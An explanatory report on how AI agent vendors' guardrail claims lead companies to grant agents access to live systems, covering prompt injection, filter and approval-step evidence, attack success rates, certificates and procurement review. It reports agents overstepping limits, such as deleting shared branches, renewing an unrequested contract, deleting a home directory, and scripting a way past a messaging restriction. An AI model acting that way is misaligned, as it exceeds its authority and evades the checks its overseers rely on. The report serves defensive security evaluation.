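# How vendors' guardrail claims are used to justify connecting AI agents to critical business systems

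## AI agents, system access and guardrails

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions, such as running database commands, making payments or sending messages, and carries them out through tools. Simpler uses of language models produce text for a person to read and act on, but an agent acts on a company's systems itself, so the company has to decide which systems the agent may reach and what it may do there. Security staff have long made that decision for employees and ordinary programs, but the practices they developed for each don't suit agents well.

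Vendors sell AI agents, the platforms they run on, or safeguards for them. They advertise guardrails, which are measures meant to stop an agent from taking a harmful or unauthorised action. A guardrail claim is a vendor's public or contractual statement about what its guardrails do. The deployer, the organisation that connects the agent to its own systems and uses it, may treat such a claim as a reason to grant access it would otherwise have withheld. The claim is sometimes a good reason, depending on the kind of guardrail and whether it addresses the harm that the new access makes possible.

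### Between an employee and a program

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, compares three ways of processing an invoice. An employee checks the invoice against the purchase order, notices anything odd and asks a superior when in doubt. A conventional program applies fixed rules and stops when the input falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses which tools to use and adapts when information is missing. Suppose the agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, which would delay the invoices, and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, but the renewal is a new contract that nobody requested. The employee would probably have recognised that, and the program would have stopped.

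The invoice case is invented, but real agents behave this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, draws on the company's internal log of misbehaviour by its coding agent, Claude Code. In one adapted entry, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Anthropic calls this behaviour "overeager", meaning that the agent pursues the user's goal but goes further than the user would have approved.

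Testing gives less assurance about an AI agent than about a conventional program. An agent can take different actions in response to identical prompts, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, May 2026 guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. A passed test is therefore weak evidence that the agent will behave the same way later.

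### How an agent reaches a system

A hypothetical retailer's customer-service staff use an AI agent to draft changes to orders. When a customer asks to swap a jacket for a larger size, the agent looks up the order and proposes the change, then an employee checks it and enters it. The vendor says that destructive actions are blocked. The retailer is now considering giving the agent write access to the live order database so that it can make the changes itself.

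Several pieces of software lie between the language model and that database. The model only takes in text and produces text. A program, often called a harness, sends the model its instructions, the customer's message and a list of available tools. The model replies with the name of a tool and its inputs, such as an order lookup and an order number. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which picks the next step, and this repeats until the task is finished. Many products connect tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface that lets agents discover and use outside services.

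The database rejects any request made without a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system. Each credential has a scope, the set of systems and operations it permits. The retailer's agent currently needs only a credential that can read orders. Write access requires a credential that can also change them, and the database checks that credential but not the agent's reason for making the change.

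In practice, agents often have wider access than anyone intended. *Back to the Future*, a post by two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes developers who give agents long-lived keys because this is the quickest way to get something running. Such a key typically gives anyone who holds it access to everything a service offers. Other deployers run the agent under an employee's account, which gives it all of that employee's rights and makes its actions hard to distinguish from the employee's in the records.

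The standard remedy is least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its task requires. For the retailer, this might mean a database account whose only permission is to edit items and addresses on orders that have not yet shipped. The rule is harder to apply to agents than to programs because much of an agent's value is that nobody has to list its steps in advance. In a draft NIST paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

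Scope also limits what an outsider can do through the agent. In prompt injection, someone places text in material the agent reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction. This works because the harness passes the model both its instructions and the material it reads as text. A customer of the retailer could write in the delivery-notes field that the price of the order should now be zero. If the agent can only draft changes, a member of staff will probably see the strange proposal and discard it. With write access, the agent could make the change before anyone looked. The customer isn't allowed to change prices, but the agent's credential may permit it. Security engineers call a trusted program misused in this way a confused deputy.

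### Access that companies have reason to hold back

The risk of giving an AI agent access is clearest with credentials for "production" systems, the live systems a business runs on, as opposed to copies kept for testing. A mistaken command there changes real orders immediately, and a deletion may be permanent.

Authority to commit money covers payments and anything that binds the company to pay later, such as the subscription renewal in OpenAI's example. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent that receives broad access to financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction". An attacker who compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions.

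Letting an agent deal with customers without review is less obviously a security matter, but a message that discloses someone's data cannot be recalled, and a customer may rely on what the agent has promised. An agent that sends replies may run on the same model with the same instructions as one that drafts them for staff, but it is riskier because nobody checks the replies before customers receive them.

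OpenAI advises an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. The five governments' agencies go further, advising that agents be used only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. There is less evidence of what access organisations actually withhold. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about the permissions they grant. Participants were fairly comfortable with bounded, low-risk access but more restrictive about sensitive data, privileged access and destructive actions. However, they were individuals responding to requests from their own tools, which is quite different from a company deciding on a purchase.

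Some deployers are reluctant to open their systems to agents, but others would do so with or without a vendor's assurance. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software-engineering agents, one participant admitted that "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". NIST reports that giving agents personal and company credentials has quickly become common.

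### Kinds of guardrail, from weakest to strongest

Limits built into the affected system can provide the strongest guarantees, and rules written into the model's instructions the weakest. Filters and approval steps fall in between, though their order is debatable.

An instruction safeguard is a rule given to the model in text, such as "never delete an order". It makes the unwanted action less likely but cannot guarantee that the model will comply. Other text in the model's input, including injected text, can outweigh the rule, and the rule can also drop out of the input. A participant in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* described sub-agents that overran their working memory, lost their instructions and deleted a user's home directory.

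A filter is separate software, often a second model, that checks text such as documents sent to an agent or commands the agent proposes, and blocks what it classifies as dangerous. It can stop a measurable share of the kinds of danger its makers have tested, but is not guaranteed to catch the next one. Anthropic published unusually specific figures for the filter in Claude Code, which reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to allow an action. In the March test, the filter wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real overeager ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter had identified the danger but misclassified the user as having consented. The sample of 52 is small, as Anthropic acknowledges, though real cases of this kind are hard to collect.

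An approval step requires a person to agree before an agent's action takes effect. If software enforces the pause, the step guarantees that someone had the chance to refuse, but not that they understood the request or even read it. Merely instructing the agent to ask first doesn't guarantee that chance, because the agent may not follow the instruction. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who had to approve every action still let through about 40% of the overreaching ones. For another group, a model screened the actions first and passed only the doubtful ones to the participant. The model flagged all seven overreaching actions, but participants still approved 46% of them.

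In a larger experiment, people approving commands caught far fewer dangerous ones than a filter did. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission request was swapped for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the filter blocked 89% of the same commands. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic sells the filter, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the mock environment, so the gap may well be narrower among people guarding their own systems. The decline over a session is harder to discount, and it agrees with NIST's warning that agents which ask too often train people to click "allow".

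The usual ranking of human approval above filtering therefore holds only when requests are rare and described in terms the person can judge. Under those conditions, the person may be able to use knowledge that a filter has no data on, such as that a particular customer always orders in pairs. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that people exercise judgement when there is something worth judging. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

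An enforced safeguard is a limit that software outside the model applies regardless of what the model decides. The strongest form is built into the affected system itself, such as a database account without permission to delete or a payment service that rejects any sum above a threshold. If the deployer has configured it correctly and left no other route open, it guarantees that the forbidden operation will not happen, but it cannot check whether a permitted operation is the right one. The retailer's database will still accept a wrong address even if it blocks the deletion of orders. An agent can also look for faults in the software that enforces the limit. Another participant in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* recalled an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way past a restriction on broadcasting messages. Even so, the study recommends enforcing high-risk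 limits beneath the level of the prompt, and OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits.

The retailer's vendor could have any of these in mind when it says that destructive actions are blocked.

### Licensing effect and risk compensation

A licensing effect occurs when a deployer grants access that it would have withheld if it did not believe a safeguard existed. A vendor's assurance has this effect if a retailer would otherwise have refused to give an AI agent write access. It does not have this effect if the retailer would have connected the agent anyway, because retyping orders is slow and a competitor has stopped doing it.

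Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels protected, which can offset some or all of the protection. Granting an agent more access is one form of it. Another is paying less attention while access stays the same, as when the retailer's staff skim the agent's drafts because the product is supposed to be safe. *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026), a study of agents that manage people's privacy settings, cautions that such tools may encourage users to "offload vigilance entirely". Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners' scrutiny varies with how much they trust the agent, but also with time pressure and the importance of the task. Neither study measured whether the added risk cancelled the protection.

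A safeguard can still justify giving an agent more access than it would otherwise get, up to the level at which the safeguard has been shown to work. OpenAI advises deployers to start with a clearly defined purpose and to consider widening the agent's capabilities as they gain evidence that the limits work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give similar advice, and recommend continuing evaluation to decide when to extend or withdraw access.

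Suppose the retailer sets up the narrow database account, plants hostile instructions in some test orders and confirms that the database rejects every deletion and every change to a shipped order. It then has good reason to let the agent edit unshipped orders, if it can tolerate and correct the occasional wrong edit. The test doesn't show whether the agent should issue refunds or write to customers. If the retailer instead issues a credential for the whole database because the vendor says destructive actions are blocked, it has based the agent's access on the vendor's claim.

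## What vendors claim and what supports the claims

The retailer's vendor says destructive actions are blocked. Most real guardrail claims are more specific and fall into five kinds. A vendor may say that a control exists, that the product is safe overall, that a safe setting is on by default, that the product blocks a stated percentage of harmful material, or that the company holds a certificate. Each kind needs different evidence, and a buyer can easily mistake one for another.

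Vendors offer these assurances as reasons to use agents more widely. ServiceNow, which sells software for running IT support and other internal services, writes, "Enterprises will not scale what they cannot secure." This claim helps sell guardrails, but it also fairly describes how cautious buyers think.

### A control exists

Microsoft (2026) sells Agent 365 as a "control plane to observe, govern, and secure agents". Literally, this means the product has functions for those purposes. A buyer may also assume that the functions are turned on, that they stop harmful actions as well as record them, and that they cover the agent being connected, but the vendor's own documentation often contradicts these assumptions.

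ServiceNow, for example, has a guardrail that looks for offensive content, prompt injection and sensitive topics. According to *Now Assist Guardian*, a ServiceNow manual page updated in March 2026, the guardrail logs offensive content and injection attempts by default, and an administrator has to configure it to block them. ServiceNow also says the guardrail may miss some injection attempts. Snyder, writing for the company, encourages customers to test with a small group before enabling the guardrails, which is sensible because a filter that blocks too much interrupts ordinary work. But a buyer who knows only that the product has prompt-injection protection may be running a system that logs attacks without blocking them.

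A product can also have a control that doesn't cover its agents. Salesforce places a set of protections, the Trust Layer, between its software and the language models it uses. *Trust Layer*, part of the developer guide to Salesforce's agent platform, lists the masking of sensitive data, such as social security numbers, among these protections. *Meet the Agentforce Trust Layer*, a Salesforce training unit for customers, states that masking is "currently disabled for agents", though available for other AI features. Härtfelder wrote in *Salesforce*, a press article about the company's security architecture for agents, that the Trust Layer removes personal data from what it sends to outside models. Salesforce may have changed the setting between these publications, but a buyer still needs to know whether masking will work for its own agent when the agent goes live.

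A control's protection also depends on what happens when it fails. Microsoft says that its security product Defender "automatically stops agents from executing unsafe actions" in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. Before an agent acts, Copilot Studio sends the plan to Defender or another monitoring system, which has one second to approve or block it. In September 2025, Microsoft said that the agent continues if it receives no response in that time. This keeps agents working when the monitor is slow, but it also means that a crashed monitor can't block unsafe actions.

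A vendor can support a claim that a control exists by showing the control working in the buyer's configuration and showing what happens when it is unavailable. A staged demonstration gives weaker support. Techzine's *ServiceNow moves beyond Control Tower to govern and kill enterprise AI* describes one in which ServiceNow intercepted an attempt to make a pricing agent set a shipping price of one dollar. This shows that the control can catch this kind of attack, but not how often it would.

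### The product is safe overall

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, invites customers to "Deploy generative AI with confidence" and promises that their data "remains completely secure and private". It says it never shares customers' inputs and outputs with model providers or uses them to train base models. A customer could hold Amazon to that commitment, but it covers Amazon's own handling of the data, so an agent that emailed someone's address to the wrong person would not breach it.

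Salesforce makes broader promises. It says that the Trust Layer delivers AI "without introducing potential security risks", and that measures including ethical testing and a usage policy "ensure that AI systems operate within safe and ethical parameters". Salesforce's *Secure Agents with the Einstein Trust Layer* tells customers that setting an agent's parameters and basing its answers on approved material will "guarantee a consistent, brand-aligned customer experience". If those parameters reach the model as text, they are an instruction safeguard and cannot guarantee that. Salesforce's *Secure Agentforce with Trusted Services* is more careful and calls the built-in protections a "strong baseline".

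Claims like these have little literal content to test, because they don't specify a task, a set of tools or a level of harm. A buyer may therefore take them to cover whatever it plans to do with the agent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give an idea of how much evidence such a claim would need. Drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, they ask four questions about an agent:

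- Does it behave the same way when it repeats a task?
- Does it keep working when a tool fails or a user rephrases a request?
- Does its stated confidence indicate when it is likely to be wrong?
- How bad are the consequences when it breaks a rule?

The researchers tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They left the fourth measure out of their overall score because averaging can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a good average. They also excluded deliberate attacks, so a vendor whose agent scored well on all four measures would still need to test it against attacks before calling it safe, and could then make that claim only for the tasks and tools tested.

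### A safe default is on

*Agent Security*, from the maker of the coding agent Cursor, states that "By default, sensitive actions require your manual approval." This default applies until someone changes the settings. Whether a person will see every action that could do damage, as a buyer may assume, depends on what counts as sensitive. Cursor's agent can edit most files in a project without asking, and the changes save immediately. The company advises users to keep earlier versions so that they can undo the agent's changes.

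Cursor also makes it hard to tell whether commands need approval by default. It says in *LLM Safety and Controls* that its product asks for approval before running any terminal command by default. Further down, it says that from version 3.6 the default mode is Auto-review, which runs commands on a pre-approved list, isolates others where it can, and has a language model decide on the rest. In that mode, a command can run without anyone having approved it. Cursor describes its run modes as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary", which is more candid than much of the marketing in this field, but a buyer has to read past the headline to find that description.

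Vendors also change their defaults. Anthropic says that Claude Code, in Manual mode, starts with read-only permission and asks before it edits a file. The default is now auto mode, in which the company's filter does that review instead of the user. Given Anthropic's test results, the change may well have made users safer. But a security team that approved the product because it asked before editing would need to review it again.

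In one post, Microsoft describes Copilot Studio agents as "secure by default" because the product includes protection against prompt injection, but also says that the built-in protections "may not be enough" for organisations with advanced security needs. Microsoft has also added a display of each agent's protection status, which it says "increases the sense of security" for the people building agents. If the protection is weaker than the display suggests, that sense of security could lead them to take more risks.

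A buyer can test a default fairly easily by installing the current version, attempting a sensitive action and seeing whether the product stops it. The buyer should also find out who can turn the default off and whether an administrator can prevent that. According to Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening*, most of the controls for enforcing a setting across an organisation require the Enterprise plan or separate device-management software.

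### A stated percentage is blocked

AWS says in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* that its filters help customers block "up to 88%" of harmful text and image content, and that a separate check identifies correct model responses with "up to 99% accuracy". That check tests whether a model's answer agrees with a document such as a staff handbook. "Up to" gives the best result, and AWS names no test set beside the figures. Neither figure measures how often an agent deletes the wrong record, though a buyer may read them as the share of dangerous events that the product will stop in its own deployment.

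In a news post, AWS calls the same 88% "accuracy", which is a different quantity. Suppose a company receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that lets everything through is right about the other 9,900, so it is 99% accurate even though it blocks none of the harmful ones. A buyer needs to know both the share of harmful messages a filter blocks and the share of harmless messages it blocks.

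A blocking rate is the percentage of test attacks that a product stops, so it depends on which attacks the testers choose and how they count successes. In a browser test that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5, an automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, and the company reported the percentage of all attacks that succeeded. The percentage of environments in which at least one attack succeeded would have been the same or higher.

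Where the agent works can matter even more. VentureBeat compared results Anthropic had published for Claude Opus 4.6 in different settings. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without additional safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. A vendor could truthfully advertise the coding result to a buyer who planned to have the model operate a graphical interface. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 also varied with the setting. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates when the attack came directly through the chat and higher ones when it came through tools and outside content, which is how attacks usually reach an agent.

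Newer models have done much better on some of these tests. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. This is probably the strongest published vendor result, but it doesn't rule out a small failure rate. If the scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, a true failure rate of 2.3% would still produce no successful attacks about one time in twenty. The sample also excludes attacks that nobody had yet thought of. Published defences have done much worse against attackers who adapt to them than against a fixed set of known attacks.

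### Repeated attempts

Even an accurate blocking rate can mislead a buyer if it describes a single attempt, because an attacker can usually try again. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attacks, so each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through. The chance that the filter stops all of 100 attempts is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

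1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

This assumes that the attempts are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't change the chances of the next. The assumption can be tested against figures for four of Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for one model, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives them for two more. *AI Firewalls Are a Layer Not a Wall* (nate, 2026), on the blog of the API company Zuplo, relays Anthropic's measurements for the fourth. The last column of the table applies the formula to each single-attempt rate.

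| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Success if independent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 5–6% | about 10% | nate |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% | Schneier on Security |

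In every row, repeated attempts succeeded less often than the formula predicts. A likely reason is that some targets are much harder to attack than others, so the easy ones fall early and later attempts fail against the hard ones. Learning from each failure has the opposite effect, because it makes later attempts better than the first. The formula is therefore a rough guide, but in each case the risk after several attempts was, as it predicts, many times the single-attempt figure.

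The attack success rate also depends on the model. On the same 15-attempt test, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model of that generation. A buyer whose agent platform can switch between models needs to know which one the vendor tested.

### A certificate is held

Anthropic offers prospective users of Claude Code a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate. A SOC 2 report gives an independent auditor's opinion on a service company's security controls and, if the company chooses, its controls in areas such as availability and privacy. In a Type 2 audit, the auditor tests whether the controls worked over a period of months, whereas a Type 1 report covers their design at one date. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that a company has a system for managing information security, with assigned responsibilities, risk assessments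 and regular reviews. ISO/IEC 42001 sets similar requirements for how an organisation manages AI.

None of these three standards limits how often an agent may take a harmful action, so a company can meet all of them while selling an agent that sometimes deletes the wrong files. A buyer may still take compliance with any of them to mean that an auditor tested the agent and found it safe. Compliance is useful evidence about the company that will hold the buyer's data, such as whether it promptly removes former employees' access. ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest to addressing the agent's safety because it requires the organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems, but the certificate covers the management process, not the behaviour of a particular agent.

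Cursor tells its customers that it is responsible for platform security and certifications, and that they configure the agent controls. The buyer therefore has to read the report behind the certificate to see which product and period it covers and what exceptions the auditor found. A standard written for agents could provide more relevant evidence if certification involved attacking the agent and measuring what it did. The buyer would then need the results and the tested configuration, because a certificate for an agent that only reads orders is of little help to a retailer whose agent will change them.

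### How much evidence vendors publish

The broadest survey of what vendors disclose is *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (February 2026). They used language models to search for candidates, found 95 and selected 30. Each had to be able to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through several steps, make changes through tools and handle varied tasks. It also had to be publicly available, usable without software engineering and important by some measure, such as heavy search traffic or a developer worth at least $1 billion. The 30 consisted of 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms, among them products from Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow.

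Seven of the researchers recorded 45 items of information about each agent, and at least one other researcher reviewed each entry. They relied on public documents and did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies provided substantive comments.

The researchers found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents. They documented third-party testing for only three (Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex) and found no information about it for 23. Only four agents had a system card, a developer's report on testing and risks, that covered the agent itself and not just its underlying model. An agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions, and the researchers warn that documents about the model alone may give buyers false assurance.

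Seven of the 13 enterprise platforms described options for setting up guardrails but did not describe sandboxing or containment, which isolate an agent to limit what it can reach. On these platforms, the customer often has to choose and configure the protection. Certificates and other assurance standards were more common than published safety tests, and only five of the 30 agents had no such standards documented. For example, HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, lists SOC 2 among the compliance credentials for its Breeze agents and names a firm that carried out penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break in), but it does not give the method or results of the testing.

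A safeguard may exist even if the vendor hasn't disclosed it. Staufer and colleagues recorded "None found" when they could find no public information, and reserved "None" for confirmed absence. A vendor may test thoroughly but show the results only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, and publishing details of a defence can help attackers. The index also describes products as of the end of 2025, excludes specialised agents such as those that only write code, and may have missed documents in languages other than English and Mandarin. It does show that a buyer relying on public information could not have checked a claim of safety for most of these agents.

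### What no product removes

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained why buyers should distrust the claim that a product can stop prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models do not separate commands from data in this way.

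From this, David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that it leaves a residual risk which no product or appliance can remove. He tells buyers to "beware" of products that claim to "stop" it and to look for vendors who understand how they reduce it. He also recommends building limits outside the model on what the system can do, and assuming that an attacker could use any tool the agent has. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice.

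His warning came before the results for Opus 5, which resisted every attack in a large test. That result weakens the practical case for his warning but doesn't refute the underlying argument, and the same model still failed 2.0% of the time on the broader test. Some vendors agree with him. OpenAI acknowledged in the same month that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The chief executive of Deliverance AI, which sells an agent platform, told Constantin (2026), in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection".

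Vendors can fairly reply that a partial filter still lowers the risk. VentureBeat reports that additional safeguards reduced the success rate of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment from 7.03% to 2.09%. If attempts are independent, ten of them would have about a 52% chance of at least one success without the safeguards and 19% with them. With a hundred attempts, the chance would fall only from near certainty to 88%. A filter therefore helps most when attackers get few tries, or when someone notices the failed ones and blocks the attackers. David C similarly argues that attackers will probably need to refine their attempts, which gives a company that monitors failures a chance to respond. A filter also helps against the agent's own mistakes, because in those cases no attacker is trying to get around it.

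The nate post accepts that filters are useful but objects to vendors who say their product "blocks" prompt injection, because the word implies a guarantee when the product only makes a successful attack less likely. This objection doesn't apply to enforced safeguards, for which "blocked" can be literally true.

Security firms sell products to address the weaknesses in built-in guardrails. Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond the Guardrail Trap* (2025) warns that relying on vendors' guardrails alone "creates a false sense of security", then presents the company's own product as "the world's most comprehensive AI security platform". The company also sells an addition to ServiceNow's guardrail under the heading "Why Native Filters Aren't Enough". Acalvio, another security company, makes a similar case for its decoy systems in SecurityInfoWatch's *Acalvio Launches Deception Guardrails to Strengthen Security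 for AI Agents*. Their criticism of ordinary guardrails largely agrees with that of the NCSC, which has no product to sell, but their own products need the same evidence as the ones they criticise. Independent test results for these products are also scarce. In November 2026, Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a small online directory, listed 17 such products from vendors' pages and other public sources, and marked its own laboratory tests of Amazon's and Microsoft's filters as pending.

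## How procurement and security review turn a claim into access

When a company considers giving an AI agent access to its systems, procurement staff check the vendor and the contract, and security staff check the risks. The order varies, but a typical review starts with a business request, followed by a vendor questionnaire, a certificate check, a risk register entry and a pilot, and ends with production approval. Reviewers get most of their information from the vendor, and it describes the product, but they have to decide on the deployment, meaning what the agent may do to the company's own systems.

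Two Australian governments have published review steps specifically for AI agents. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025) is a voluntary guide for New South Wales state agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* (June 2026) extends the federal government's technical standard for AI. Both are written for public agencies, but a private buyer could follow most of their advice.

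### The business request

The retailer's orders team asks for permission to let the agent change orders directly. The team cites the hours staff spend retyping the agent's drafts and the vendor's statement that the product blocks destructive actions.

At this stage reviewers mainly ask whether the task needs an agent. Digital NSW gives agencies a checklist of ten task features, such as free-text input, a chain of dependent decisions, high volume and a measurable result, and says that the more a task has, the stronger the case for an agent. None of the ten concerns the damage the agent could do. Agencies consider that later, before the pilot, when the project may already have a budget and a deadline.

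The wording of the access request affects every later step. The Digital Transformation Agency says agencies must define the business need and narrow the scope of each agent. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), an independently published framework for evaluating business agents, recommends listing the supported and prohibited tasks, the data and the tools, and warns that a vague boundary makes the evaluation fail. A reviewer can test a request to "edit items and addresses on orders that have not shipped", but a broader request to "connect the agent to the order database" also covers refunds, deletions and every customer's history. The vendor's claim then appears to cover all of them.

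Some requests never reach a reviewer because the company has already approved the vendor. According to *AI insights integrated agents*, a UK government publication, vendors are adding extensive agent interfaces to their existing products, and these let non-technical users set up complex behaviour that runs on a schedule or in response to an event. Suppose the retailer approved its order-management software three years ago and the vendor now adds an agent to it. The original review is still useful evidence about the vendor's finances, encryption and data handling, but it didn't cover an agent that chooses its own actions, because the product had none at the time. If the retailer treats the agent as already approved, it saves weeks of review without anyone having to decide to skip it.

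### The questionnaire and the certificate

Security staff next send the vendor a questionnaire or ask for one it has already completed. A current example for AI systems is the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It pairs each control with a question, such as "Are audit policies reviewed annually?", and leaves space for the respondent to justify the answer and supply evidence. The controls come from a larger matrix, which had 243 objectives in 18 security areas, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026).

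The Alliance intends the questionnaire as the last of four steps, as Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026) explains. An organisation first identifies the AI systems it needs to protect, then chooses the controls that apply to its role and systems, puts them in place, and finally checks compliance. A buyer that starts by sending out the questionnaire skips deciding what its order database needs protection from.

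The retailer's reviewer asks whether the product prevents destructive actions. The vendor answers yes and attaches its documentation. The answer may be perfectly honest and still rest on the vendor's default settings and its own idea of "destructive", which might include deleting a table of orders but not overwriting ten thousand addresses. The reviewer would learn more by asking three narrower questions:

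- Which component refuses the action?
- Does it still refuse when the agent's credential permits the action?
- What happens when that component is down?

In *AI Vendor Security Questionnaire*, published by the security company Reco, Nakash (2026) lists 40 questions and argues that standard forms may not fully address matters such as limits on autonomous action. Nakash recommends deciding in advance which answer to each question is a red flag, so that the responses lead to a defensible decision to approve, approve with conditions, pilot or decline. Nakash also describes questionnaire answers as "claims made on one day about a product that changes weekly" and advises buyers to verify them against live data from their own systems. As a security company, Reco has an obvious interest in that advice, but Cursor and Anthropic have both changed the default approval settings of their coding agents,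 so a correct answer about those settings could have become wrong soon after a buyer filed it.

Vendors also complain about the forms. Sethu (2026), writing for Docket, which sells marketing agents, describes a contract that has sat with the buyer's lawyers for three weeks because the vendor can't fully answer a security questionnaire designed for conventional software. Sethu claims most agent deals fail this way. Docket's chief executive adds that buyers "check the SOC 2 box and think they're done". These are a seller's impressions, but both could be true. A long form full of questions that don't fit the product may lead everyone to settle for the item that is easiest to verify.

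Checking a certificate usually means confirming that it is genuine, current and issued to the right company. As explained earlier, the certificate itself mostly covers how the vendor manages security. Rigour can also vary widely within a single scheme. The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI programme has levels that start with self-assessment, as Campus Technology notes, so a buyer who sees only the programme's name can't tell whether anyone outside the vendor checked the answers. More generally, Sure distinguishes compliance evidence from control. A system can produce dashboards, records of human review and logs that show how an unauthorised payment happened, yet still fail to block the payment.

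### The risk register

A risk register is a company's list of known risks, usually with the likelihood and impact of each, the controls against it, the remaining risk and the person responsible. The company uses the vendor's statement here to justify a lower risk score. The retailer's entry might read: "Agent deletes or corrupts live orders. Impact high. Control: vendor guardrail blocks destructive actions. Remaining risk low."

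The guardrail in that entry is a compensating control, a measure that a company accepts in place of one it normally requires. The retailer normally requires a second employee to approve any bulk change to live orders. The agent would work without that approval, so the reviewer has to list another control, and the vendor has supplied one. If nobody tests the guardrail, the register still treats it as equal to the employee it replaces, and managers who read the entry later will see "low" without learning that the rating relies on the vendor's untested claim.

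Security teams routinely substitute one control for another, and a tested guardrail can be a good substitute. For Digital NSW's "vendor alignment" check, an agency confirms that the product fits its values and risk controls, which it can do by reading documents. For "guardrail effectiveness", it validates that policy checks, anomaly detection and shutdown paths work, which takes a test. The retailer's reviewer read the documents but recorded the result as though it came from a test. A better entry would name the harm, the settings and credential used in the test, the date and what the guardrail missed.

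The entry also needs to name a person who is accountable for the agent. The Digital Transformation Agency says agencies must assign human accountability for an agent's decisions and should monitor the whole system, including third-party agents and tools. A vendor doesn't take ownership of the risk just because its guardrail is listed as the control.

### The pilot

Reviewers first see the agent at work in a pilot. Digital NSW advises agencies to begin with low-risk, "safe-to-fail" pilots in which the agent has little autonomy and a person stays involved. This is sensible for a first trial, but the precautions also limit what reviewers can learn from it.

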